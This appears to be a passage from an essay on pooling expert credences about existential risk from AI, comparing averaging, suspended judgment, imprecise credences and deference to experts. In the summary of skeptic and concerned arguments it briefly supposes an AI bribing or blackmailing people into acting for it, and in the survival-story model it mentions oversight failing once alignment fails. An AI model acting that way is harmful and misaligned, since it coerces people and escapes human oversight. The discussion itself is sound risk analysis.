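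The starting credence determines whether each expert's opinion is evidence for or against catastrophe. An expert who started at 50% and now says 20% must have found evidence against catastrophe, so the concerned expert's opinion makes the minister less worried. From a start of 1%, the same 20% reflects strong evidence for catastrophe, which outweighs the skeptic's evidence against it. From a start of 0.1%, even the skeptic's 0.12% is a slight increase, and the combined figure is 23%, higher than either expert's. Two experts who both said 5% would give a combined figure of about 0.3% from a start of 50% and about 22% from a start of 1%.

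The geometric mean of odds falls between these approaches. Easwaran and colleagues give two people whose opinions are perfectly coordinated a weight of one half each, so that together they count as one independent opinion. For a listener who starts at 50%, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The geometric mean therefore averages the strength of the experts' evidence instead of adding it up.

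For these two numbers, 0.03% is the hardest answer to defend. It treats the two camps' opinions as independent, but the participants had read the same background material and heard one another's arguments for weeks, so they shared much of their evidence. It also assumes a starting credence of 50%, and few people would think human extinction as likely as not before looking into it. How independent the opinions are depends on the camps' members, and no formula can determine that or which starting credence the minister should use. If the disagreement is mainly about how to interpret shared evidence, the plain average is easier to defend. The geometric mean is a compromise for someone who thinks that ratios between small probabilities should count.

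### What each formula gets right and wrong

Multiplying odds is attractive because it can let agreement strengthen an opinion. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage asks a colleague, who has independently reached 96% confidence in the same dosage. The first doctor should become more confident, but averaging would lower his credence to 96.5%. Multiplying the odds raises it to about 99.9%.

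This strengthening can also go too far. Suppose a coin comes from an urn that contains only fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. Two people each have a credence of 0.6 that it will land heads. Multiplying their odds gives 0.69, which is higher than the chance of heads for any coin in the urn. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by applying the rule to their credences about which kind of coin it is, which lowers the answer to 0.62. The same problem can arise with experts on AI risk if their estimates rest on views about how AI development works, since two similar estimates may reflect one shared theory.

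The plain average gives different answers depending on whether the minister averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test produces a result that both experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptic moves from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned expert from 20% to 71%, so their new average is 36%. If the minister had instead averaged first and then updated her 10.06%, she would have reached 53%. She can remove the discrepancy by shifting weight toward the concerned expert, who thought the result more likely, but then she is no longer weighting the experts equally. The geometric mean of the odds gives her 15% in either order.

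The plain average also gives different answers depending on whether the minister averages the experts' conclusions or the steps behind them. In the earlier example with four conditions, a two-in-three chance for each made catastrophe about 20% likely, and a one-in-five chance for each made it 0.16% likely. Those conclusions average to 10%. If the minister instead averages the two estimates for each step and multiplies the results, she gets 3.5%. The geometric mean of the odds has a milder version of this problem, giving 1.9% when she averages the conclusions and 2.9% when she averages the steps.

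The plain average does better in another respect, because it gives the same total for catastrophe whether the minister pools one figure or pools extinction and permanent disempowerment separately and adds them. Suppose the skeptic thinks nine-tenths of his 0.12% is extinction, and the concerned expert thinks nine-tenths of her 20% is disempowerment. If the minister takes geometric means over the separate outcomes, the total falls from 1.70% to about 1.0%, although neither expert has changed their mind about the overall risk.

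| | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for 0.12% and 20% | 10.06% | 1.70% | 0.03% from a 50% start, 2.9% from a 1% start |
| Experts who agree keep their number | Yes | Yes | Only if it equals their starting credence |
| Agreement can strengthen an opinion | No | No | Yes |
| Order is irrelevant when adding experts one at a time | No | No | Yes |
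| Shared new evidence has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | Yes, after updating the starting credence too |
| Dividing outcomes more finely leaves the total unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| One answer of exactly zero forces the result to zero | No | Yes | Yes |

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the problem of order with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. When the person at 0.3 averages with the others one at a time, she ends at 0.6 if she starts with the person at 0.5, or at 0.525 if she starts with the person at 0.8. A minister can avoid this by pooling all the estimates at once. Estimates of zero are more troublesome in practice, because some respondents give existential catastrophe a probability of exactly 0%, and someone who wants to use a geometric mean has to discard or alter their answers.

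### Why averages forecast well, and what changes for a single event

On ordinary questions, averages do well because people's errors partly cancel. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on Monday and 50% on Tuesday, another gives the reverse, and it rains on both days. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Each forecaster averages 0.13 over the two days, while their average forecast, 70% on both days, scores 0.09. The average did worse than a different forecaster each day but better than both overall. In a larger group, someone will nearly always beat the average on any given question, but seldom the same person every time.

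Consulting more people also helps, provided that they judge independently. If each of 99 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Elga appeals to the same effect when he says that one person's judgment should carry little weight against 99 independent peers.

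With a single event, one of the two experts will always turn out to have been better than the average. That will be the skeptic, at 0.12%, if there is no catastrophe this century, and the concerned expert, at 20%, if there is one. But whatever happens, the plain average's Brier score cannot be worse than the mean of the two experts' scores. It would score 0.010 against their mean of 0.020 without a catastrophe, and 0.809 against 0.819 with one. So a minister who would otherwise pick an expert by coin toss should expect a better score from averaging. The geometric mean has no such guarantee under the Brier score. At 1.70%, it would score far better than the experts' mean if no catastrophe happened, and clearly worse if one did.

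Other advantages of averaging depend on having a track record. Averaging does not remove an error that all the experts share. Forecasters who predict hundreds of events can discover such an error and correct for it, and they can also learn which formula works best. Nobody can do either for existential catastrophe. Success on everyday questions may not show which formula to trust for very small probabilities, because formulas that give similar answers on everyday questions can differ greatly when some of the estimates are very small. For estimates of 20% and 60%, the plain average is 40% and the geometric mean of odds gives 38%. For estimates of 0.12% and 20%, the plain average is about six times the figure from the geometric mean of odds.

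### What an average hides

Two experts who both said 10.06% would give the minister the same average as two who said 0.12% and 20%, but with the second pair she has much more to gain from finding out who is right. If a review exposed a fatal mistake in the skeptic's reasoning, she should move close to 20%, whereas a mistake by one of the two experts who agreed might give her no reason to move at all. A briefing that gave her only the average would leave out information she needs.

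A defender of averaging can reply that the minister should keep the individual estimates and pool them only when she has to decide. The experts' disagreement makes no difference to a choice that depends only on how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who gives 0.12% and 20% a 50% chance each of being right should accept the same bets on catastrophe as someone who started with a single estimate of 10.06%. This is a good reply if the minister can defend the 50–50 weighting, but if she has no more reason to choose it than 30–70, she might prefer to keep the whole range from 0.12% to 20%.

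## The case for suspending judgment

A minister who keeps the whole range from 0.12% to 20% and declines to pick a number within it has suspended judgment about the size of the risk. Philosophers more often discuss suspending judgment about whether a claim is true. Richard Feldman argued in 2006 that peers who know they disagree about a claim should suspend judgment about it. He accepts the Uniqueness thesis, so he thinks that when two peers still disagree after sharing their evidence, at most one of them is being reasonable, and neither can tell which. Each should therefore suspend judgment about whether their own belief is reasonable. Feldman adds that someone with no view on whether it is reasonable to believe a claim should have no view on the claim either.

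Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* illustrates the case for suspending judgment with Jack and Jill, who disagree about what happened to the Neanderthals. Jill can find no fault in Jack's reasoning. According to Feldman, that is evidence that her grounds are inadequate, so she should give up her belief, and Jack should give up his for the same reason.

Applying this to AI requires a claim that one expert believes and the other denies, such as "The risk is at least 1%," which the concerned expert accepts and the skeptic rejects. "Humanity will survive AI this century" doesn't qualify, because both experts think it probably will. Feldman would have them both suspend judgment on the 1% claim. The plain average of their estimates is about 10%, well above 1%, so averaging would have them both accept it.

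Seminar objects that Feldman's advice pushes toward skepticism across large areas of inquiry, because peers are apt to disagree about any complicated subject. Holley (2013), in *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality*, doubts that the advice fits disputes in which people start from very different assumptions. Feldman supposes that the two sides can share even their evidence for those assumptions, and Holley thinks this treats deep disagreements too much like ordinary ones. Holley's doubt also applies to the AI camps, since they disagree about whether slow change or the displacement of weaker species is the normal course of events.

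Unlike Jill, the minister has no belief to give up, which makes her position easier. She needs a reason to stay undecided after hearing the experts' opinions.

### Why no number may be warranted

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation, and that a forecaster's unexplained guess does not provide one. They compare such a guess to an announcement that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without seeing the evidence.

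Those who favor suspending judgment look for a better basis for estimating AI risk in three places. The first is past records. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. The second is theory, which lets scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, even though nobody has seen a large one hit the Earth. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance. The third is the judgment of forecasters who have been right about other things.

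Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that the first is better using Brier scores, and about a hundred million using logarithmic scores. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because they come from scoring all the forecasts together. A couple of thousand of the second forecaster's 1% predictions would be enough to notice that only about half as many came true as expected, but nobody has that many resolved forecasts of global catastrophes.

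Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. If the estimates are inflated, the minister should lower them rather than suspend judgment, as she should if they are merely unreliable. To lower them, she would need to know that most of the errors are overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive, and they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

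A second argument against using any number is that calculated estimates vary widely with their assumptions. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They think such optimism about all four is hard to justify, and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

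Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that the model describes risk and leaves out uncertainty. In this distinction, which goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, people face risk when the odds are known, as with a fair die, and uncertainty when the odds are unknown or undefined. The list of four survival stories is probably incomplete, and nobody can say how many are missing. Adding one unknown story with even odds would cut the 6.25% to about 3.1%, and adding four such stories would cut it to 0.39%.

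Grossi also shows that the answer depends on how finely someone divides the known stories. Some methods of overseeing AI would themselves rely on well-behaved AI, so they would fail whenever alignment failed. Separating those methods from the others raises the 6.25% to about 9.4%. All these figures come from someone who claims to know nothing about the stories and so gives them even odds. Ignorance therefore does not determine any particular number, and a credence of 50% is a poor way to express it.

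The stories may also affect one another. A failed attempt to ban AI research could leave people less able to oversee the systems that developers build anyway. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where accidents may have ended the funding that would have produced safer reactors.

Grossi concludes that the only warranted estimate is one that depends on what we assume about the unknown stories, which rules out both a single number and a range. Rejecting ranges seems too strong, because an additional way to survive cannot make destruction more likely. Anyone who trusted the 6.25% for the four known stories could still put the risk between 0 and 6.25%. The better objection is that nobody should trust the 6.25%, since it came from giving even odds to things nobody understands.

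### Keeping every expert's view

Someone who accepts these arguments still needs a way to express what the experts have told her. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed one as part of a broader argument, in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), that the precautionary principle should govern what people believe and not what they do. His ecumenical principle requires a decision-maker to consider every expert's view, and not only those of the most prominent or influential experts. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, quotes the three rules with which Peterson makes this precise:

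1. A decision-maker must believe a claim if and only if every expert believes it.
2. She may believe a claim if and only if at least some experts believe it.
3. She must not believe a claim if and only if no expert believes it.

The minister may therefore believe either that the risk is at least 1% or that it is lower. Peterson avoided probabilities because he thought a combined figure would look more precise than the evidence behind it.

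Elkin argues that the second rule is inconsistent with the principle it is supposed to express. If the most influential experts believe a claim and the others deny it, the rule lets a decision-maker side with the influential ones, which the principle was meant to prevent. A defender of Peterson could reply that considering a view does not require adopting any part of it. But even on that reading, a minister who had already decided what to do could nearly always find an expert whose opinion permitted it.

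Elkin's replacement is an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The decision-maker's set contains every expert's probability. If two equally reliable medical experts give a treatment a 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of reducing symptoms, her credence is {0.3, 0.9}. The average, 0.6, would hide how far apart the experts are and suggest that the evidence favors the treatment. Peterson's rules would let her believe that the treatment works and disregard the expert who doubts it.

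The two AI experts' estimates form the set {0.12%, 20%}. Strictly speaking, 5% is not in the set, because neither expert holds that view. Even if the minister suspends judgment, she cannot treat the risk as zero or as more likely than not.

### Belief and Plausibility

A set of probabilities shows how far the experts differ, but not how much each of them claims to know. Lohn proposes asking experts for that separately, and explains why with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side in six is certain to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. The three unseen sides might also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the player had to give a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

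Lohn proposes that each expert divide 100% among the case for catastrophe, the case against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share for catastrophe, and Plausibility is that share plus ignorance. The probability is the share for catastrophe divided by the sum of the shares for and against. A very small amount of evidence for catastrophe can therefore produce a high probability if there is also little evidence against it.

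He uses this to show that two camps whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, at 0.1% and 25%, could have the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | Case for catastrophe (Belief) | Case against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example the camps agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and it probably isn't what happened. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had definite arguments for expecting catastrophe, so, as Lohn says, their Belief was presumably higher than the skeptics'. Few of them would have agreed that they were 99.8% ignorant. But nobody asked them how ignorant they were, and nobody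 could have inferred it from their probabilities alone.

Lohn also describes ways of combining two experts' estimates. The simplest example assumes that neither expert admits any ignorance, so the skeptic's 0.12% for catastrophe implies 99.88% against, and the concerned expert's 20% implies 80% against. Multiplying the two figures for catastrophe gives 0.024%, the extent to which the experts agree that it will happen. Multiplying the two figures against gives 79.9%, and the remaining 20.1% is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, so the combined Belief is 0.02% and the Plausibility is 20.1%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03%.

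Different assumptions about the same two estimates produce very different results:

| Assumption about the experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no ignorance | Yager's rule | 0.02% | 20.1% |
| Independent, no ignorance | Dempster's rule | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Independent, no case against catastrophe, only ignorance | Either rule | 20.1% | 100% |
| Independent, no ignorance, but the minister considers each only 30% reliable | Yager's rule | 4.2% | 55% |
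| Same evidence, no ignorance | Logarithmic pooling | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The third row shows how much the result depends on what an expert means by the other 80%. Lohn compares it to testimony in court. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the jury has 80% Belief in the suspect's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence. More surprisingly, the minister's Belief in catastrophe rises from 0.02% to 4.2% in the fourth row, where she trusts both experts less. Once she allows that the skeptic may be unreliable, his denial no longer cancels most of what the concerned expert says.

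The last row best fits the participants in the adversarial collaboration, who had read the same material. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. When neither expert admits ignorance, this method gives the same answer as the geometric mean of their odds, with no range. It cannot recover uncertainty that the experts never reported, so a minister who wants to use it has to ask them how strong they think the evidence is on each side.

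Lohn concedes that having several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that some cases produce paradoxes. When experts conflict, Belief and Plausibility may not be lower and upper limits on the probability. Experts would still be quantifying something unknowable, and they might do it less accurately than with probabilities, which are more familiar to them. He defends the approach mainly as a clearer way to think and talk about risk.

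### Deciding without a number

The minister still has to decide what to do, however she records her ignorance, because delay is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a comparison with the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgments, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

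Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

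If a policy must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible, preventing catastrophe cannot count among its benefits. The expert who puts the risk at 20% can then influence only the choice among policies that the expert at 0.12% would accept anyway. In practice this is close to adopting the lowest estimate. It may be the right rule for a government that is reluctant to restrict people's freedom, but it needs a separate defense, since ignorance about the risk is not a reason to favor low estimates. Lohn expects that admitting ignorance could lead to alarmingly high Plausibility figures and more aggressive policy. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* finds it unreasonable to dismiss AI risk either out of confidence that it is negligible or in the belief that society should ignore it even if it isn't. Someone who has suspended judgment cannot be confident that the risk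 is negligible.

A more sympathetic response to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author is worried about existential risk from AI. The 2026 post compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is true. Strict standards of evidence are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But the author thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. Still, AI may advance too quickly for strict standards to be met in time. When researchers at METR tried to repeat an experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, the design broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid working without AI. The author still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support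 serious technical standards. On this view, suspending judgment is a reasonable default, but how risky it is depends on how fast AI advances.

Medical ethics committees face a similar choice when they review trials of treatments that doctors already use. Lie, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative effectiveness research*, distinguish cases in which experts agree that nobody knows which treatment is safer from cases in which each side thinks it does know. In 2002 the leading American guideline recommended the drug clopidogrel for heart patients who could not tolerate aspirin, and gave the evidence its highest grade. Specialists in stomach bleeding disagreed. Chan wanted to test clopidogrel against aspirin combined with a drug that protects the stomach, but the ethics committee relied on the guideline and at first refused. When the trial eventually went ahead, the aspirin combination was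 far better at preventing repeat bleeding.

A committee that declared the risks impossible to judge would have had no basis for approving the trial either. Lie and colleagues recommend that committees assess the range of expert opinion instead of the medical evidence, and they argue that committees can still use a range to make a choice. Suppose one expert puts the rate of side effects at 1% for treatment A and 3% for treatment B, while another puts them at 2% and 1%. Treatment A has the better worst case and an equally good best case, so they favor it. However, they assume that each expert is equally likely to be right, and someone who suspends judgment declines to assume this. Without that assumption, the second expert's preference for B is as good a guide as the first expert's preference for A.

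The minister's range may be too wide to offer even that much help. Researchers' public estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and Elkin's rule would include them all. New evidence would do little to narrow this range. If everyone saw a test result that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, an estimate of 0.01% would rise to about 0.1%, and one of 99.9% to about 99.99%. The wide range accurately reflects what experts think, and a narrower one would only hide their disagreement, but a minister who treated every number in it alike could rule out very few policies.

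A minister could shorten the list of experts, but the result would depend heavily on whom she left out. Averaging also requires choosing experts, but one outlier affects a range much more than an average. If a hundred experts say 1% and one says 90%, their estimates average 1.9% but range from 1% to 90%. Lie and colleagues would count professional societies and groups at leading institutions, and leave out individuals with idiosyncratic opinions or obvious biases. That would help exclude extreme estimates, but it selects experts partly by their prominence, which the ecumenical principle was meant to avoid. It would also be hard to apply to AI. Nine of the eleven skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters rather than AI specialists, so a minister who admitted only specialists would exclude most of the skeptics before hearing their arguments.

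## The case for deferring to one camp

A minister with good reason to trust one camp more than the other could adopt that camp's estimate instead of using an average or a range. The difficulty is finding a reason she can assess without being an expert on AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compares people in her position to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees.

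Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### What a novice can check

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge because they rely on many claims that she cannot verify. The minister can still watch how the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman takes that as a sign that the first knows more, though he warns that quick, fluent answers may only show practice at debating. The test gives her little help with AI, because both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had answers to each other's arguments.

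Counting the experts on each side is easier, but it can mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, and he proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in some field and 20% of the false ones. A novice who starts at 50% and learns that the expert accepts a claim should move to 80%. If an equally reliable colleague has judged the claim independently and also accepts it, the novice should move to 94%. The colleague's agreement multiplies the novice's odds by this factor:

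chance that the colleague agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the colleague agrees if it is false

For the independent colleague, the factor is 80 ÷ 20, or 4. For a colleague who always repeats the expert's opinion, it is 1, so the novice should stay at 80%, even though that colleague is as reliable as the expert. The factor is also 1 for someone who follows the expert only 40% of the time, if he is no more likely to do so when the expert is right. Agreement counts when the colleague had some chance of noticing a mistake, for example because he looked for flaws in the expert's reasons and found none. A small group of independent thinkers can therefore outweigh a large group of followers.

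The eleven people in each camp of the adversarial collaboration should count as fewer than eleven opinions, because they are not fully independent of one another. Most of the concerned participants came through one funder and the effective altruism movement. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), written from inside that movement, complains of "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders. The skeptics all came from one forecasting tournament, and most of them shared a method.

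Experts who sensibly listen to one another make this problem worse. In Lewis's example, Adam has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and Beatrice has 0.4. She hears his view and moves to 0.6. Charlie starts at 0.4, hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice, and averages the three to get 0.6. The three original opinions average only 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends that people keep two figures, one for how the evidence looks to them and one that takes other people's opinions into account. A minister who plans to combine several experts' views should ask each expert for the first figure.

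Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them look for methods and beliefs they accept themselves. If a whole field shares a bias, its credentials will not reveal it. Financial interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case. The minister is probably in this position, since many of her possible advisers work for AI companies or depend on donors who already think the risk is serious.

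Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy. Nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction, so the minister has to use records on other subjects or on shorter-term questions about AI.

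### The concerned camp's claim to deference

The concerned camp's members have usually studied this question longest. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for reputable safety researchers and for generalists who knew AI well, and several recruits also had strong public records of forecasting short-run events. Some skeptics admitted that they were out of their depth on technical questions. One, asked to forecast the price of computing power, wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here."

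The camp also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn publicly about superhuman AI. They and Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. People have an obvious reason not to warn that their own life's work may be disastrous, so such warnings are more credible when they do come. Some other members of the camp make their living from concern about AI, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

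Two laureates against one is a very small majority, and the three are longtime collaborators. The award recognizes skill at building AI, which may not include skill at predicting what AI will do to the world. The supplement advises readers to judge the arguments instead of counting scientists, but it also treats the split as evidence that the field is immature, since experts in a mature field would not disagree this much about how a machine works. AI developers can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them, so this immaturity does not prevent them from making something dangerous. Immaturity is usually more reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. The lack of understanding in AI is a good reason to worry, but a poor reason to defer to Hinton and Bengio, because if nobody understands the machines,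 their high estimates are no better grounded than LeCun's low one.

The concerned camp has a better reply to the forecasters, who often start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. The camps disagree about whether AI resembles earlier technologies or the arrival of a more intelligent species, so skill at choosing base rates for elections and wars may be of little use in judging AI risk. One concerned participant said that this disagreement "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points."

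### The skeptical camp's claim to deference

Superforecasters have the kind of track record that Goldman values most, and the minister can check it without understanding AI. The most natural base rate also favors them, since no technology has ever wiped out humanity.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a stronger argument for following the skeptics. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the commenter says, and if one fails to persuade intelligent people whom the organizers chose for their predictive records, that is strong evidence that it is wrong too. The commenter sees the same pattern in philosophy, where many arguments with plausible premises convince their authors and few others. The commenter also argues that the concerned have more to lose by changing their minds. If they are right, they are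 among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster gives up little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

The argument would be more convincing if Rosenberg and colleagues had picked superforecasters at random. They instead recruited skeptics who had already put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, so it is less surprising that the skeptics remained unpersuaded. One of the skeptics also called long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable.

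Skeptics have technical reasons too. LeCun argues that systems trained mainly on text learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine want to dominate. In spring 2023, some of the skeptical participants expected that dangerous AI would need conceptual breakthroughs, as well as advances in robotics that were unlikely by 2100. They thought AI might run short of useful training data, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans, as with self-driving cars. The concerned participants replied that developers might build dangerous AI by extending and combining existing methods, that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the minister can compare some of these expectations with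 what happened.

### Whose expertise is relevant

A minister who decides to trust the experts still has to decide who counts as an expert. If she defers to AI researchers as a profession, she gets their median estimate of 5%, which matches neither camp's estimate.

Each profession knows about part of the question. People who build AI know what current systems can do, but few have studied how societies collapse. Security specialists can judge how hard it would be to break into military networks or kill very large numbers of people. Economists study how quickly businesses adopt new technology, and philosophers can check whether an argument's steps follow from one another. Forecasters have practice estimating probabilities from incomplete information.

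Lewis uses an example from the early days of rocketry to warn against deferring to the wrong profession. Astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible agreed with the rocket pioneers about the acceleration it would require, but they were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. He suggests that a person might work out for herself which considerations bear on a question, and defer to the relevant experts about how much weight each one deserves. The minister could then consult security specialists about security and economists about growth.

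She would still have to combine their answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. Economists might be able to narrow that gap, but no profession specializes in what such growth would mean for existential risk, and the participants disagreed about it. Ten thought the growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that rapid growth would show that people had powerful AI under control, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

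Some philosophers doubt that searching for the right expert is worthwhile. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices and are vulnerable to much the same biases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts will not reliably reach a better-justified judgment. These arguments give the minister reason to trust experts less, but not to rely more on her own judgment.

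### Whether an outsider may back a minority

After hearing both camps, the minister may find one more convincing. Lewis would tell her to give that impression almost no weight. His rule is to identify the people most likely to know, then believe whatever they agree on. If they disagree, she should "have little confidence in any answer." He imagines someone who studies macroeconomics for months and sides with the neo-Keynesians. Economists who have spent their careers on the subject remain divided, and Lewis thinks one more amateur's opinion adds hardly any evidence for either side, even when that amateur is oneself.

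Anyone who wants to overrule the experts has to answer his question, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases isn't enough, because amateurs have them too. And even someone who discredits a whole profession may find that well-informed people outside it also reject her view.

Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the concerned camp, thinks outsiders can do better than this. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that institutions often perform badly because of the incentives their members face, and that an outsider can sometimes tell. He says that finding the right expert in an existing dispute takes much less work than becoming one, just as picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometer race is far easier than winning it. He followed the arguments of Scott Sumner, an economist outside the mainstream,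 watched whose near-term predictions came true, and came to believe that the Bank of Japan was making a mistake. *Book review* (2017) places the book between the mainstream's excessive respect for institutions and the cynicism of most outsiders.

Yudkowsky advises people to bet on their judgments and learn from the results. He once lost a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, which he made because he had been reading attacks on theoretical physics. He admits that many people who look for contrarian experts end up trusting faith healers.

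Lewis replies that even good contrarians are wrong more often than right. When one attacks a consensus, people should become less confident in it, but they should not adopt the contrarian's view. In the discussion of his essay, a defender of modesty dismisses the Bank of Japan example because Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognized authority. The same commenter credits the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, with one big win, on AI. That exception is awkward because the minister's question is about AI, but people can be right that a subject deserves attention and still greatly overestimate the risk.

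The two men would give a government different advice. Lewis quotes Sumner, the contrarian Yudkowsky chose to follow, as saying that he argues for his own theories as a researcher but thinks a dictator should implement the consensus view. A minister who took Sumner's advice could fund the camp that persuaded her and encourage it to make its case, but would not base the law on its estimate. Since there is no consensus about the size of the risk, she would have to average the estimates or suspend judgment. Lewis concedes that in a badly divided field, modesty offers only "a counsel of despair."

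Yudkowsky's approach would let a minister examine both camps' incentives and follow the one whose arguments and short-term predictions had held up better. She could also act before the experts agreed, which may matter as much with AI as it does in an epidemic. However, several of his successes were private decisions, such as ordering a stronger dandruff shampoo from abroad, where a mistake would have harmed mainly him. If a minister chooses the wrong expert, her mistake affects everyone. Her successor might also be just as convinced by the other camp and reverse the policy.

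Lewis passes on a suggestion that could help her test her impression. A contrarian and a doubter agree to hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The doubter pays the fee if the expert changes their mind as the contrarian predicted, and otherwise the contrarian pays. A government could hire readers from several professions who had not taken a side.

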